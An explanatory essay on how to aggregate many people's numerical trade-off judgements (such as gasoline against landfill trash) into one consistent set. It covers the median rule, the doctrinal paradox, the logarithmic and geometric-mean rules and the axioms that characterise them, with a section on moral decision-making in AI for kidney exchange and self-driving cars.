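# Choosing societal trade-offs by aggregating human judgements

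## Putting numbers on trade-offs between social goods

Societies constantly weigh goods and harms against each other, such as fuel against landfill, one patient's survival against another's, or fairness against efficiency, but mostly without stating a rate of exchange. One proposal is to set the rate by asking many people for a number and combining their answers under a fixed rule. The proposal comes from social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual votes, preferences or judgements into collective decisions. *Crowdsourcing Societal Tradeoffs* (2015), by Conitzer, Brill and Freeman, three computer scientists at Duke University, gives the proposal's standard example: using one gallon of gasoline is as bad as creating how many bags of landfill trash?

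### What the number is for

Suppose x bags of trash do as much harm as burning one gallon of gasoline. A government could use x to set Pigovian taxes, which discourage a harmful activity by charging for it. If it already charges 50 cents for a bag of trash, and x is 2, the matching tax on a gallon of gasoline is a dollar. It could also use x to decide when an old car should be replaced. A new car burns less fuel, but scrapping the old one and building the new one also does harm. Suppose, using invented figures, that replacing the car saves 150 gallons a year and does as much harm as 600 bags of trash. The fuel savings make up for that harm in two years if x is 2, but take four years if x is 1, in which case a car with three years left should not be replaced.

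Conitzer and colleagues also considered well-meaning people who act separately. One agent could cut a lot of landfill trash but doesn't because she cares more about gasoline, while another could cut a lot of gasoline use but doesn't because he cares more about trash. Both may prefer that both cuts happen, and a shared x would probably have led them to make those cuts. Here x hardly needs to be right, because a wide range of values would lead both agents to act, and the gain comes from their using the same one. That counts against letting every group set its own rate. Two countries might reasonably want separate values, and a person might trust the median answer of her friends over that of strangers, but separate values bring back some of the waste that a shared one removes.

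Scientists can sometimes measure x directly. If two activities are harmful only because they emit carbon dioxide, x is the ratio of their emissions. Gasoline and trash are harder to compare because each causes more than one kind of harm. Burning gasoline emits carbon dioxide and adds to a country's energy dependence, while a landfill gives off methane, which warms the climate and can explode. Chemists can measure the gases, but not how much a society ought to mind energy dependence. For most pairs, Conitzer and colleagues doubt that a correct value of x exists, and they want to use a collective subjective assessment informed by the science. They also suggest testing the procedure on questions with measurable answers, to see whether voters with expert advice get them right. Success would give some reassurance about borderline cases, but the test would mainly show whether people absorb facts.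 It would give little reason to trust how they weigh methane against energy dependence.

People also know about different things, which a plain vote ignores. Traders in a prediction market buy and sell contracts that pay out if some event occurs, so they tend to trade where they know more than others do. A market on x could never pay out this way, because no event will reveal the true x. Conitzer and colleagues suggest instead rewarding people whose values are close to those that later participants propose. This would reward people for anticipating opinion, and would reward knowledge only to the extent that the later participants are well informed.

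### One pair of activities

A year later, *Rules for Choosing Societal Tradeoffs* (Conitzer, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) stated the problem formally. An activity is anything people weigh against something else. The paper's activities are harms, such as using a gallon of gasoline or clearing an acre of forest, but the definition also works for goods, such as sparing a person of a given kind. The trade-off value from activity a to activity b is the positive number x for which one unit of a is as bad as x units of b. The value from b to a is 1/x. A voting rule is a fixed procedure that turns everyone's ballots into a result. It is strategyproof if nobody can get an outcome they prefer by misreporting what they think.

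With only two activities, each ballot is a single number, and there is a strong case for taking the median, the middle answer when the ballots are in order. The case needs one assumption, called single-peakedness, that each voter has a favourite value and likes other values less the further they are from it on either side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives tax rates as an example. A libertarian's favourite rate is lower than a socialist's, but both like a rate less as it moves away from their favourite.

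Given that assumption, and an odd number of voters, everyone whose favourite is at or above the median prefers the median to any lower number, and those people are a majority. By the same reasoning, a majority prefers the median to any higher number. The median therefore beats every rival in a head-to-head majority vote, which makes it a Condorcet winner. The economist Duncan Black proved this in 1948.

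The median is also strategyproof, meaning that no voter can gain by lying about what she wants. If three voters want x to be 1, 2 and 3, the median is 2. If the voter who wants 3 reports 6, or even 600, the median stays at 2. She can move it only by reporting a number below 2, which takes the result further from 3. The average is also 2 if everyone is honest, but she can raise it to 3 by reporting 6. A group of voters can't gain from a joint lie under the median either. To push the median up, somebody whose favourite is at or below it must report a number above it, and that person ends up worse off.

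Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied rules in which voters with single-peaked preferences report only their favourite outcome. He showed that if such a rule is strategyproof, ignores who cast which ballot, and is efficient (it never picks an outcome when another would suit everyone better), then it takes the median of the votes, possibly with some fixed ballots added. There are always fewer fixed ballots than voters. A designer can use them to shift the result without giving anyone a reason to lie. For example, if the votes are 1, 2 and 3, adding two fixed ballots at 5 raises the median from 2 to 3.

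Strategyproofness only removes the incentive to misreport what one wants. A gasoline dealer who wants x as low as possible for the sake of the business can honestly report a tiny number, and the rule counts that ballot like any other.

### Three activities

Adding a third activity, clearing an acre of forest, creates a consistency requirement. If clearing an acre is as bad as using 200 gallons of gasoline, and using a gallon is as bad as producing 2 bags of trash, then clearing an acre must be as bad as producing 400 bags. In general, the value from a to b times the value from b to c must equal the value from a to c. Ten activities make 45 pairs, but once a society has valued nine of the activities in units of the tenth, consistency fixes all 45 values.

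The pairwise median rule, the obvious extension of the median, takes the middle answer separately for each pair. Conitzer and colleagues showed in 2015 that this rule can fail with only three voters.

| | Acre of forest, in gallons of gasoline | Gallon of gasoline, in bags of trash | Acre of forest, in bags of trash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Voter 2 | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| Voter 3 | 200 | 3 | 600 |
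| Median | 200 | 2 | 300 |

Each voter is consistent, since 100 × 2 = 200, 300 × 1 = 300 and 200 × 3 = 600. The medians are inconsistent, because 200 × 2 = 400 but the median in the last column is 300. This happens because each median comes from a different voter, with the 200 from voter 3, the 2 from voter 1 and the 300 from voter 2. If the same voter had given the median answer on every pair, the medians would have matched that voter's ballot and so been consistent.

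An official who used these medians would soon get contradictory answers. Suppose a project would save an acre of forest but create 350 bags of trash. By the direct median, the acre is worth 300 bags, so the project should not go ahead. Converted through gasoline, the acre is worth 400 bags, so it should. Worse, an official who treated the three medians as fair exchange rates would accept an acre of cleared forest in place of 300 bags of trash, then 200 gallons of burned gasoline in place of the acre, then 400 bags of trash in place of the gasoline. These swaps would add 100 bags of trash in total, even though each one seemed neutral.

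This is why Conitzer and colleagues, in the 2016 paper, require a rule for trade-offs to always return a consistent set of values (or several sets, if there is a tie), even when the ballots are inconsistent. If the medians are inconsistent with each other, the result must differ from at least one of them. The logarithmic rule is one attempt to depart from the medians as little as possible. It chooses the consistent set closest to everyone's answers on a logarithmic scale.

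### The doctrinal paradox

Legal scholars had encountered a similar problem decades earlier, in courts with more than one judge. Kornhauser and Sager (1993) called it the doctrinal paradox in *The One and the Many*. In the usual example, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is legally liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

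| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every judge reasons correctly, but a majority finds a valid contract, a majority finds a breach, and a majority finds the defendant not liable. The defendant loses if the court votes on the issues and applies the law to the results, but wins if it votes on the verdict. Kornhauser and Sager thought that neither method was always better. They recommended that the judges discuss which one suits the case and then take a "metavote" on it.

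Conitzer and colleagues say only that their example is reminiscent of such cases, but the match is very close. Turn the three voters' numbers into yes-or-no questions. Is a gallon of gasoline at least as bad as 2 bags of trash? Voters 1 and 3 say yes. Is an acre of forest at least as bad as 200 gallons? Voters 2 and 3 say yes. Anyone who accepts both claims must accept that an acre is at least as bad as 400 bags, and only voter 3 does. Row by row, these are the judges' answers. (One difference is that a voter could consistently accept the 400 bags while rejecting one of the other claims, whereas a judge could not find liability without both findings.)

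List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, showed that the trouble goes well beyond courts and beyond majority voting. In one of their examples three workers vote on giving up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. A majority agrees that the danger is serious, a majority that the measure would be effective, and a majority that the loss of pay is bearable, yet all three workers reject the sacrifice, since each of them denies one of the premises. List and Pettit then proved an impossibility theorem, an early result in what is now judgement aggregation, the study of how to combine people's linked judgements into one coherent set. They asked for a procedure that

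- accepts any combination of individually rational judgements;
- ignores whose judgements they are;
- treats every proposition alike, so that the same pattern of support always brings the same collective answer.

If the questions include two separate claims and their conjunction, no procedure that meets these conditions always produces a complete and logically coherent set of collective judgements.

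The theorem is about yes-or-no judgements and does not directly apply to ratios, but each way around it has a counterpart for trade-offs. A group can hand the decision to one person, whose ballot will be consistent if that person is. It can hope that opinions line up from left to right, so that one member is in the middle on every question. Or it can give some questions priority and derive the rest, as the court does when it votes only on contract and breach. With the three voters above, putting the two gasoline questions first yields 400 bags for an acre of forest. Starting with the two forest questions yields 300 ÷ 200, or 1.5 bags for a gallon, and starting with the two trash questions yields 300 ÷ 2, or 150 gallons for an acre. Each order gives consistent ratios, but the ballots provide no reason to prefer one order to another.

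How much a group should care about coherence depends on whether people are reporting preferences or judgements when they name a value for x. Kornhauser and Sager (1986) drew this distinction in *Unpacking the Court*. "I prefer meat" and "I prefer fish" do not conflict, and neither speaker has a reason to reconsider. But "meat is the healthier food" and "fish is the healthier food" do conflict, and at least one speaker is wrong. In *The Many as One*, Kornhauser and Sager (2004) describe three friends choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Two want the bistro, one for its food and the other because it is close. A majority thinks that food quality should decide, and a majority thinks the rib restaurant has the better food. The friends should still go to the bistro, because a group that is pooling preferences does not need to examine the reasons behind them.

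It is unclear whether the gasoline question asks for a preference or a judgement. Defending the median as a strategyproof rule means treating x as a preference, since the argument assumes that each voter wants the result close to her own number. But if voters need to be informed, x is a judgement that they can get wrong. Consistency matters on either reading because officials have to use the numbers together.

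### Patients, passengers and machines

AI ethics took up this problem in work on machines that make life-or-death choices. *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) starts from two cases, a self-driving car that cannot avoid a crash and the algorithms that already match donors to patients in kidney exchanges. One of its suggestions is to collect human judgements about many such dilemmas, describe each dilemma by its morally relevant features, and train a model to predict the judgements. People will disagree about which features matter and how much. The designer must then either adopt the values of one person or group or aggregate the values of many, for instance by letting models of many people vote on each decision or by keeping only the values that everyone shares.

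*Moral Artificial Intelligence and the Societal Tradeoffs Problem*, a plenary lecture from the same year (Conitzer, 2017), linked this directly to the trade-off between gasoline and trash. It asked whether, and to what extent, a car should put its passengers' safety ahead of other people's, and a matching algorithm should consider a patient's age. Answering "to what extent" requires a ratio. Inconsistent ratios are a particular problem here because a machine that ranks patients needs an order. For example, three voters comparing three kinds of patient, A, B and C, might give ratios for A to B, B to C and A to C of (1.2, 1.2, 1.44), (1.5, 0.5, 0.75) and (0.6, 1.5, 0.9). Each voter is consistent, but the medians are 1.2, 1.2 and 0.9, which put A before B, B before C, and C before A. This is Condorcet's paradox of cyclical majorities, and an algorithm that used these medians could not decide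 which kind of patient to put first.

Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues also respond to the worry that a machine trained on human judgements can never be morally better than people are. They reply that aggregation may cancel out one person's idiosyncratic mistakes, so that the combined view is better than any individual's. That is plausible for errors that really are idiosyncratic, but aggregation does not remove a bias that most voters share. If the votes are combined by taking the median, the biased judgement can become the result.

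### Kinds of evidence

Whether such a scheme can work is partly a mathematical question. A proof covers every possible set of ballots if its assumptions hold, but it can't establish assumptions about real voters, such as that their preferences are single-peaked. Simulated votes can estimate how often a known problem occurs under the spread of opinion the programmer chose. Researchers can also fit a model to a person's recorded choices and test whether it predicts that person's next choice, but this doesn't show whether the choice was good.

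Surveys such as the Moral Machine, an online questionnaire about self-driving cars in unavoidable crashes, record what very large numbers of people choose when their answers have no real consequences. Experimenters can randomly vary a question's wording or format to measure how much this affects the answers. The few working systems, in kidney exchange and elsewhere, provide evidence about what an organisation can build and what its members will accept, but usually without a comparison group. People who agree on all of these findings can still disagree on the moral question of whether a count of opinions should decide who gets a kidney.

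## Theory: which rule turns many people's ratios into one consistent set

The three voters' medians (200 gallons of gasoline for an acre of forest, 2 bags of trash for a gallon, 300 bags for an acre) are inconsistent, so at least one must change. In their 2016 paper, Conitzer and colleagues score every consistent set of ratios against the ballots and keep the set with the best score. Which set that is depends largely on how the score measures disagreement.

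### Adding up plain differences

The simplest score adds up the absolute differences between the proposed value and each voter's value across all voters and pairs. The linear rule picks the consistent set with the lowest score. It is closely related to the Kemeny rule, a voting rule that picks the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the voters' rankings.

The three consistent sets that keep two of the medians and derive the remaining value score as follows.

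| Acre in gallons, gallon in bags, acre in bags | Gap on forest–gasoline | Gap on gasoline–trash | Gap on forest–trash | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200, 1.5, 300 | 200 | 2.5 | 400 | 602.5 |
| 150, 2, 300 | 250 | 2 | 400 | 652 |
| 200, 2, 400 | 200 | 2 | 500 | 702 |

No other consistent set beats 602.5, so the linear rule makes a gallon of gasoline as bad as 1.5 bags of trash. It arrives at that ratio for a bad reason: the forest answers run into the hundreds while the gasoline–trash answers run from 1 to 3, so departing from the median on gasoline and trash barely changes the score.

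Now shrink the unit of forest ten-thousandfold, as in going from square metres to square centimetres. The voters' forest answers become 0.01, 0.03 and 0.02 gallons, and 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06 bags. Nobody has changed their mind about anything. But the forest numbers are now tiny, so the linear rule protects the gasoline–trash median and bends a forest value instead. It returns 0.015, 2 and 0.03, which is 150 gallons and 300 bags for the original unit. A gallon of gasoline has gone from 1.5 bags to 2, although nobody touched the units of gasoline or trash. If the government charges 50 cents a bag, the matching gasoline tax rises from 75 cents to a dollar because someone measured forests differently. (The switch comes when the unit is a hundredth of the original, where the two answers tie.)

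Reversing the questions causes a similar problem. Suppose we ask how many acres of forest are as bad as a gallon of gasoline, or as a bag of trash. An answer of 200 becomes 1/200, so the forest numbers are again tiny and the rule again leaves the gasoline–trash median unchanged. The result is now the last row of the table, with an acre worth 200 gallons or 400 bags, so the same opinions have produced all three rows.

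Conitzer and colleagues turn these two complaints into axioms, meaning conditions that a good rule should meet:

- *Independence of choice of units.* If the unit of one activity changes and every ballot changes to match, the result should change by the same conversion and in no other way.
- *Independence of edge directions.* If a question runs from b to a instead of from a to b, so that every answer x becomes 1/x, the result for that pair should become its reciprocal and the other results should stay put. (An edge is a pair of activities, drawn as a line between two points.)

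The linear rule fails both.

### Stretching the scale

The repair still minimises total disagreement but measures each disagreement differently. A function g gives every positive ratio a position on a line, and the disagreement between a proposed value t and a voter's value v is the distance between their positions, |g(t) − g(v)|. The rule adds up these distances over all voters and all pairs and picks the consistent set with the smallest total. Each choice of g defines a distance-based rule, such as the linear rule, with g(x) = x, or the logarithmic rule, with g(x) = log x.

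With two activities and an odd number of voters, every one of these rules picks the median if g is strictly monotone (always rising or always falling). If a proposed value t is below the median m, and their positions on the ruler are a distance D apart, replacing t with m moves the result exactly D closer to every voter whose answer is m or more, and at most D further from everyone else. Voters at or above the median outnumber the rest by at least one, so the total distance falls by at least D. The reverse argument covers values above the median. Any such g gives the same result because only the order of the answers matters.

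The function g must also be strictly monotonic. If g rises and then falls, for example, three voters can give answers x < y < z for which z scores at least as well as the median, y.

The rules in this family therefore differ only when there are three or more activities. With two, the arguments for using the median in a single comparison apply to all of them.

### Why the score should be a sum of distances

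Theorem 1 of the 2016 paper justifies minimising a sum of distances by deriving it from three conditions on the score. Requiring a rule to have a score hardly restricts it, because any rule that returns the voters' values when they all agree has one that assigns 0 to the sets the rule selects and 1 to all the others. The conditions restrict how the score breaks up into parts.

Agent separability requires the total score to be a sum of one score per voter, all calculated with the same formula. Edge separability requires the total to be a sum of one score per pair of activities, again with the same formula. The remaining condition is that the rule picks only the median when there are two activities. By Theorem 1, any rule that meets these conditions is a distance-based rule for some strictly monotone g.

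The two separability conditions reduce the choice of rule to the choice of one function, h(x, y). This is the penalty when a voter answers x on some pair and the result is y, with h(x, x) = 0. The median condition then determines the form of h in two steps.

The penalty must be symmetric. If h(x, y) were smaller than h(y, x), the rule could fail to choose the median. With n + 1 voters at x and n at y, the median is x. Choosing x gives a total penalty of n × h(y, x), and choosing y gives (n + 1) × h(x, y). For large enough n, the total for y is smaller, so the rule would not choose the median.

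The penalty must also add up along the line, so that h(x, y) + h(y, z) = h(x, z) whenever y lies between x and z. Suppose the sum on the left is larger than h(x, z). With n voters at x, n at z and one at y, the median is y, but for large n the total penalty is larger at y than at z. Suppose instead that the sum is smaller than h(x, z). With n + 1 voters at x and n at z, the median is x, but for large n the total penalty is smaller at y than at x.

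A symmetric penalty that adds up in this way is a distance along a ruler. The ratio 1 is at zero, and every other ratio x is at distance h(1, x) from it, to the right if x is above 1 and to the left if it is below. The function g gives each ratio's position on the ruler. Squared gaps, the usual measure in statistics, do not add up this way, because the penalty between 1 and 3 is 4, while the penalties between 1 and 2 and between 2 and 3 sum to 2.

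### Why the ruler should be logarithmic

Theorem 1 leaves the spacing of the marks open, and unit independence settles it. Conitzer and colleagues use a strong form of the condition, which applies to scores and not just to results. Multiplying both a voter's answer and the proposed value by the same k must leave the penalty unchanged:

|g(kx) − g(ky)| = |g(x) − g(y)| for all positive k, x and y.

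Suppose that g is increasing (the decreasing case is the same with the signs flipped). Rearranging gives g(kx) − g(x) = g(ky) − g(y). The left side contains x and the right side doesn't, so both must equal some number that depends only on k. Setting x = 1 shows that this number is g(k) − g(1). Adding a constant to g shifts the whole ruler and changes no distance, so let g(1) = 0. Then

g(kx) = g(k) + g(x).

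If a function g turns multiplication into addition, then g(4) is twice g(2), g(8) is three times g(2), and g(√2) is half of g(2). The value of g(2) therefore determines g at every power of 2, including fractional powers. These powers are so closely spaced that, if g is monotone, its values between them are determined too. The only solutions are g(x) = c × log x, where c is a nonzero constant. Neither c nor the base of the logarithm affects which set the rule selects, because changing either one multiplies every score by the same factor. This gives Theorem 2, which states that the logarithmic rule is the only distance-based rule that meets strong unit independence and uniquely picks the median when there are two activities.

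On a log scale, a value twice a voter's answer is as far off as a value half that answer, whether the answer was 2 or 200. The direction of the comparison (A to B or B to A) doesn't affect the size of the error, because log(1/x) = −log x.

The complaint about square centimetres concerned only a rule's results, and strong unit independence requires more than that. Whether the plain condition always implies the strong one was an open problem in 2016. Conitzer and colleagues proved that it does for every smooth enough g, meaning one whose slope stays between two positive bounds on any closed interval of positive numbers. They construct ballots that leave the rule exactly tied between two outcomes. If g violates the strong condition, a change of units eliminates at least one of those outcomes. A rule that satisfies the plain condition but not the strong one would therefore need a g with kinks,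 jumps, or flat or vertical stretches.

The approach has a forerunner in decision analysis, where the usual problem is that one person's pairwise ratios contradict each other. Cook and Kress (1988), in *Deriving weights from pairwise comparison ratio matrices*, listed axioms for the distance between two tables of ratios, proved that only one distance satisfied them, and used the consistent table nearest to the person's original one to set the weights. The 2016 paper instead places conditions on the voting rule, and its case for the median can draw on Black's and Moulin's arguments about voters.

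### The same three voters

The logarithmic rule doesn't settle the original example. On each of the three pairs, the highest answer is three times the lowest (300 and 100 gallons, 3 and 1 bags, 600 and 200 bags), so the best possible score on each pair, reached at its median, is ln 3, about 1.10. If the medians had been consistent, the total would have been 3 × ln 3, or ln 27.

The medians are inconsistent by a factor of 4/3, since 200 × 2 is 400, not 300. Lowering the forest–gasoline value from 200 towards 150 moves it away from the voters who said 200 and 300 and towards the voter who said 100. Two distances grow and one shrinks, so the total distance rises by the logarithm of the factor by which the value moved. The same is true of lowering the gasoline–trash value from 2 towards 1.5, or of raising the forest–trash value from 300 towards 400. The total is therefore ln 27 + ln(4/3) = ln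 36, about 3.58, whether one pair absorbs the whole 4/3 or several share it.

So (150, 2, 300), (200, 1.5, 300) and (200, 2, 400) all tie, as does every consistent set between them, such as (180, 1.8, 324). The first three are the results the linear rule gave under different units and directions. Those units and directions determined which of the three it gave, and the ballots give no reason to prefer any of them.

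Because of the tie, the matching gasoline tax could be anything from 75 cents to a dollar. A project that saves an acre of forest but creates 350 bags of trash is worth doing at some of the tied values and not at others, so the official from the earlier example still can't decide, even though the numbers no longer contradict each other.

A tie can even leave open which of two activities is worse. In Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2019), *A Better Algorithm for Societal Tradeoffs*, the example has three voters with these answers:

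| | Gasoline in units of trash | Trash in units of deforestation | Gasoline in units of deforestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Voter 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Voter 3 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Median | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Zhang and colleagues give the solution (0.5, 4, 2), which is voter 2's ballot. Its score is 12 with base-2 logarithms, and they prove that no consistent set scores lower. But voter 1's ballot also scores 12, so it is also optimal. A unit of gasoline is half as bad as a unit of trash in one optimal answer and twice as bad in another.

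Ties usually matter less in large groups, because the tied values for a pair cannot lie on opposite sides of any voter's answer. Suppose two sets tied for best, and some voter's answer on some pair lay strictly between their two values. The set halfway between them on the logarithmic scale is also consistent. Its distance from each answer is at most the average of the other two sets' distances, and strictly less for the answer in the middle. Its total distance would therefore be smaller than the best total, which is impossible. Tied values for a pair must therefore fall in a gap between neighbouring answers. With thousands of voters most gaps are small, although an electorate split into two camps could leave a wide gap where the result falls.

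The rule that Theorem 2 singles out can return several tied sets, which Conitzer and colleagues allow for by defining a rule as something that returns one or more sets. Whoever uses it therefore needs a tie-break, and a careless one makes the result depend again on which way the ratio is expressed. For instance, the midpoint between 1.5 and 2 bags per gallon is 1.75. Expressed in gallons per bag, the same range runs from 1/2 to 2/3, and its midpoint is 7/12, or about 1.71 bags per gallon. Averaging the logarithms avoids this discrepancy. In the gasoline example, the tied set that splits the factor of 4/3 equally is about (181.7, 1.82, 330.2), which happens to be the geometric-mean rule's result.

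### Reading the result as an estimate

Conitzer and colleagues also give a statistical justification for distance-based rules. They suppose that a correct set of trade-off values exists and that each ballot is a noisy observation of it. The maximum-likelihood estimate is then the set of values that would make the actual ballots most probable. Condorcet thought of voting in roughly this way in 1785, and the economist Peyton Young later showed that the Kemeny rule gives a maximum-likelihood estimate under one kind of noise.

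In the noise model for trade-offs, each voter draws an answer for each pair, independently of the other voters and the other pairs. The probability of an answer v when the true value is t is proportional to e^(−|g(t) − g(v)|). The probability of a whole set of ballots is the product of these probabilities, so its logarithm is a constant minus the total distance. Maximizing the probability of the ballots is therefore the same as minimizing the total distance. When g is the natural logarithm, an answer of twice or half the true value is half as likely as the true value, and an answer ten times too high is a tenth as likely.

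The statistical reading requires a constant of proportionality that doesn't depend on the true ratio. The logarithmic rule meets this requirement if the probability distribution is over the logarithms of the answers. Under the linear rule, the constant depends slightly on the true ratio, because ratios can't go below zero, which cuts off part of the distribution when the true ratio is small. The statistical reading therefore fits the logarithmic rule better.

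The model also almost never produces a consistent ballot, because it draws the answers on three linked pairs separately. Conitzer and colleagues say we can either treat real voters' consistency as a remarkable accident or throw out the inconsistent ballots and rescale the probabilities. Both choices lead to the same logarithmic rule.

A larger difficulty is that there may be no true trade-off to estimate. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating Quantitative Relative Judgments*, applied the same mathematics to contests, where something like a truth exists. They treated each past race as one voter's judgements, such as "A finished ten minutes ahead of B", and used the combined judgements to predict later contests. Differences in minutes add up in the way that logarithms of ratios do, so minimising the absolute errors here is equivalent to the logarithmic rule. On chess, Formula 1,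 marathon and programming results, this method was always among the best, and so was a version that minimised squared errors. Taking each contestant's average or median result was never among the best at predicting margins. This is decent evidence that the method recovers real differences in ability from scattered comparisons. But those estimates could be checked against later contests, and no later event can check an estimated trade-off between gasoline and trash.

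Conitzer and colleagues had themselves doubted in 2015 that such a pair has an objectively correct value. If it doesn't, it is unclear what people's answers could be noisy estimates of. A cluster of answers is poor evidence of a correct value, because answers would cluster in the same way if people had read the same newspapers. And if half the public says 1 bag and half says 10 because they care about different things, it is wrong to treat their answers as errors about a common number.

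Even where true values exist, the statistical justification for the rule implies that a very large electorate would hardly need it. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, study voters who are independent and alike, each with less than a 50% chance of guessing too low and less than a 50% chance of guessing too high. As the number of such voters grows, the probability that the median is exactly right on every question approaches 1. The truth is consistent, so the chance of inconsistent medians approaches zero. Medians also approach the true values under the logarithmic noise model. In a very large electorate that met the statistical assumptions, the pairwise median rule would therefore do nearly as well, and there would be little inconsistency to repair. Large inconsistencies between the medians of a million ballots would be a sign that the assumptions are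 false. Dietrich and List call their assumptions very unrealistic, because people share evidence and evidence sometimes misleads everyone at once. When they allow for that, larger groups still do better on questions where people tend to be competent, but their reliability usually levels off below certainty.

Even if there is no correct answer to estimate, the outcome can still be described as the nearest consensus. According to *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021), the Kemeny ranking is both a maximum-likelihood estimate and the ranking that voters could agree on with the least total change to their ballots. Similarly, the logarithmic rule finds the consistent ballot that everybody could move to with the least total movement. That is an intelligible aim for people who simply disagree, but on its own it gives little reason to prefer this rule. According to *Distance rationalization of social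 rules* (2016), almost every known voting rule selects the nearest consensus under some definition of distance and of consensus, so the case for this particular distance has to come from the axioms.

### How much each axiom contributes

Without unit independence, the linear rule is allowed again, as is a rule for every other strictly monotone g. Direction independence cannot replace unit independence. The function g(x) = x − 1/x satisfies direction independence, since swapping x for 1/x only flips the sign, but the resulting rule still depends on the units. Theorem 2 does not use direction independence.

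Without the median condition, one could square the logarithmic distances before adding them, which leads to the geometric-mean rule, or raise them to some other power. All of these rules are separable, and their results don't depend on the units or on the direction in which each ratio is stated. The reason to prefer the logarithmic rule is therefore the argument for using the median in a single comparison. That argument is strongest when voters each want the result to be close to their own number.

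Edge separability does the most to determine the rule, and it has the weakest defence. The median condition covers only two activities and unit independence covers only measurement, so neither settles how to weigh a departure from the median on one pair against a departure on another, which is the central problem once there are three activities. Edge separability settles this by adding up the pairs with equal weight. Without it, a designer could count forest–gasoline answers double because people know more about them, or could take medians on two chosen pairs and calculate the rest. Both methods give consistent results, treat all voters alike, don't depend on the units and pick the median when there are only two activities.

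In statistical terms, edge separability treats each pair as independent and equally reliable evidence, even though pairs share activities. Someone who overestimates the harm of clearing forest by a factor of two, but is otherwise accurate and consistent, will be wrong on every pair that includes clearing forest. With ten activities, that one mistake makes nine of the 45 answers wrong, and the logarithmic rule counts it nine times.

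In the three-voter example, the result depends on which questions the survey asks, even though each voter is consistent and any two of their answers determine the third. If the survey leaves out forest–trash, the logarithmic rule returns only (200, 2, 400). If it leaves out gasoline–trash, the rule returns (200, 1.5, 300), and if it leaves out forest–gasoline, the rule returns (150, 2, 300). Asking all three questions produces the tie.

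Conitzer and colleagues simulated voters by giving each activity a true score, adding a random error to each voter's score for each activity, and calculating the ratios from the results. This seems more realistic than the noise model in their proof, and it always yields consistent ballots. But it also links the errors on different pairs, so the logarithmic rule no longer gives the maximum-likelihood estimate. With the bell-shaped errors they used, the geometric-mean rule gives that estimate instead.

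Still, there are reasons to weight all pairs equally. Real people's answers probably won't be consistent, so a third answer adds information because it can offset an error in the first two. Equal weights are also a natural default when nobody can say which pairs people judge best. But this default is less well justified than treating voters equally. Many people believe on moral grounds that each person should have an equal say, whether or not the voters are independent sources of evidence, and that principle doesn't apply to pairs of activities.

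### Why this is not an impossibility theorem

Results about voting rules are often impossibility theorems, and Arrow's theorem of 1950 is the standard example. As *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (2025) states it, no voting rule for three or more candidates can satisfy all of the following: if everyone prefers one candidate to another, so does the group; the group's ranking of two candidates depends only on how voters rank those two; and no single voter dictates the group's ranking. Zhang and colleagues remark that, somewhat unusually, the axioms for trade-offs determine a single rule "instead of leading to impossibility". They note that the Kemeny rule has a similar characterisation, which Young and Levenglick proved in 1978.

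It would be easy to conclude that numbers rescue social choice where rankings fail. Ballots with ratios do carry more information, since they record how much worse one activity is than another. But the extra information doesn't remove the conflict. Dietrich and List proved an impossibility theorem that covers numerical judgements whenever three or more of them constrain each other, as they do if one is the product of two others. Their example is a panel of experts estimating a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output, and trade-off values among three activities have the same structure. The theorem rules out any method that does all of these things:

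- accepts every combination of consistent ballots;
- always returns a consistent result;
- ignores who cast which ballot;
- favours neither of two ballots when the whole group is divided between them;
- settles each question using only the answers to that question;
- keeps its result when one more voter switches to exactly that result.

Distance-based rules, with a tie-break where they need one, satisfy every requirement except that each question be settled separately. Dietrich and List call this requirement issuewise independence, and it plays the same role as Arrow's condition about pairs of candidates. The axioms of the 2016 paper avoid impossibility because they don't include it. Edge separability sounds similar, but it applies only to the score. The score for gasoline and trash depends only on the answers about gasoline and trash, while the result for that pair also depends on what people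 said about forests, because the three results have to be consistent. Every distance-based rule returns a consistent set by definition, so the axioms could not have ruled out every rule.

Claussen and Røisland (2007), in *A quantitative discursive dilemma*, found that whether any method can satisfy both independence and neutrality depends on the form of the function connecting the variables. Independence can be satisfied when the answers are linked by multiplication. If every ballot is consistent, the geometric means of the answers are consistent too, so the geometric-mean rule can settle each pair separately. The rule fails only the last item in the list above.

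*Numerical Judgment Aggregation* (Smits, 2025) builds a general framework for combining numerical judgements and expresses the trade-offs problem within it. However, Smits reports having no formal tool yet for characterising rules that violate independence. The axioms for the logarithmic rule are therefore separate from those for most of its rivals, which makes the rules hard to compare directly.

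Giving up independence seems reasonable. Dietrich and List ask why the group's judgement of a product should depend only on people's answers about the product, when their answers about its two factors also seem relevant. But they also prove that under any rule without independence, some voter can sometimes pull the result for one pair towards their own view by misreporting their view of another.

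## Theory: extreme answers, false reports and the choice of what is compared

The logarithmic rule restores consistency by changing at least one median, but for the three voters' ballots it does not determine which one. The main alternative, the geometric-mean rule, multiplies the n answers for a pair and takes the nth root, which here gives about 182 gallons or 330 bags for an acre and 1.82 bags for a gallon. These values are consistent without adjustment, because the product of two geometric means is the geometric mean of the products.

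### The analytic hierarchy process

The rule is best known from the analytic hierarchy process, a decision method that Thomas Saaty set out in a 1980 book. *The Seven Pillars of the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Saaty, 1999) describes how a decision-maker compares criteria and options two at a time, saying how many times more important or preferable one is than the other on a scale from 1 to 9. The method calculates weights from each table of ratios, and an option's final score is its weighted sum over the criteria. A group can combine its members' answers pair by pair before calculating any weights, and Saaty's school uses the geometric mean for that step.

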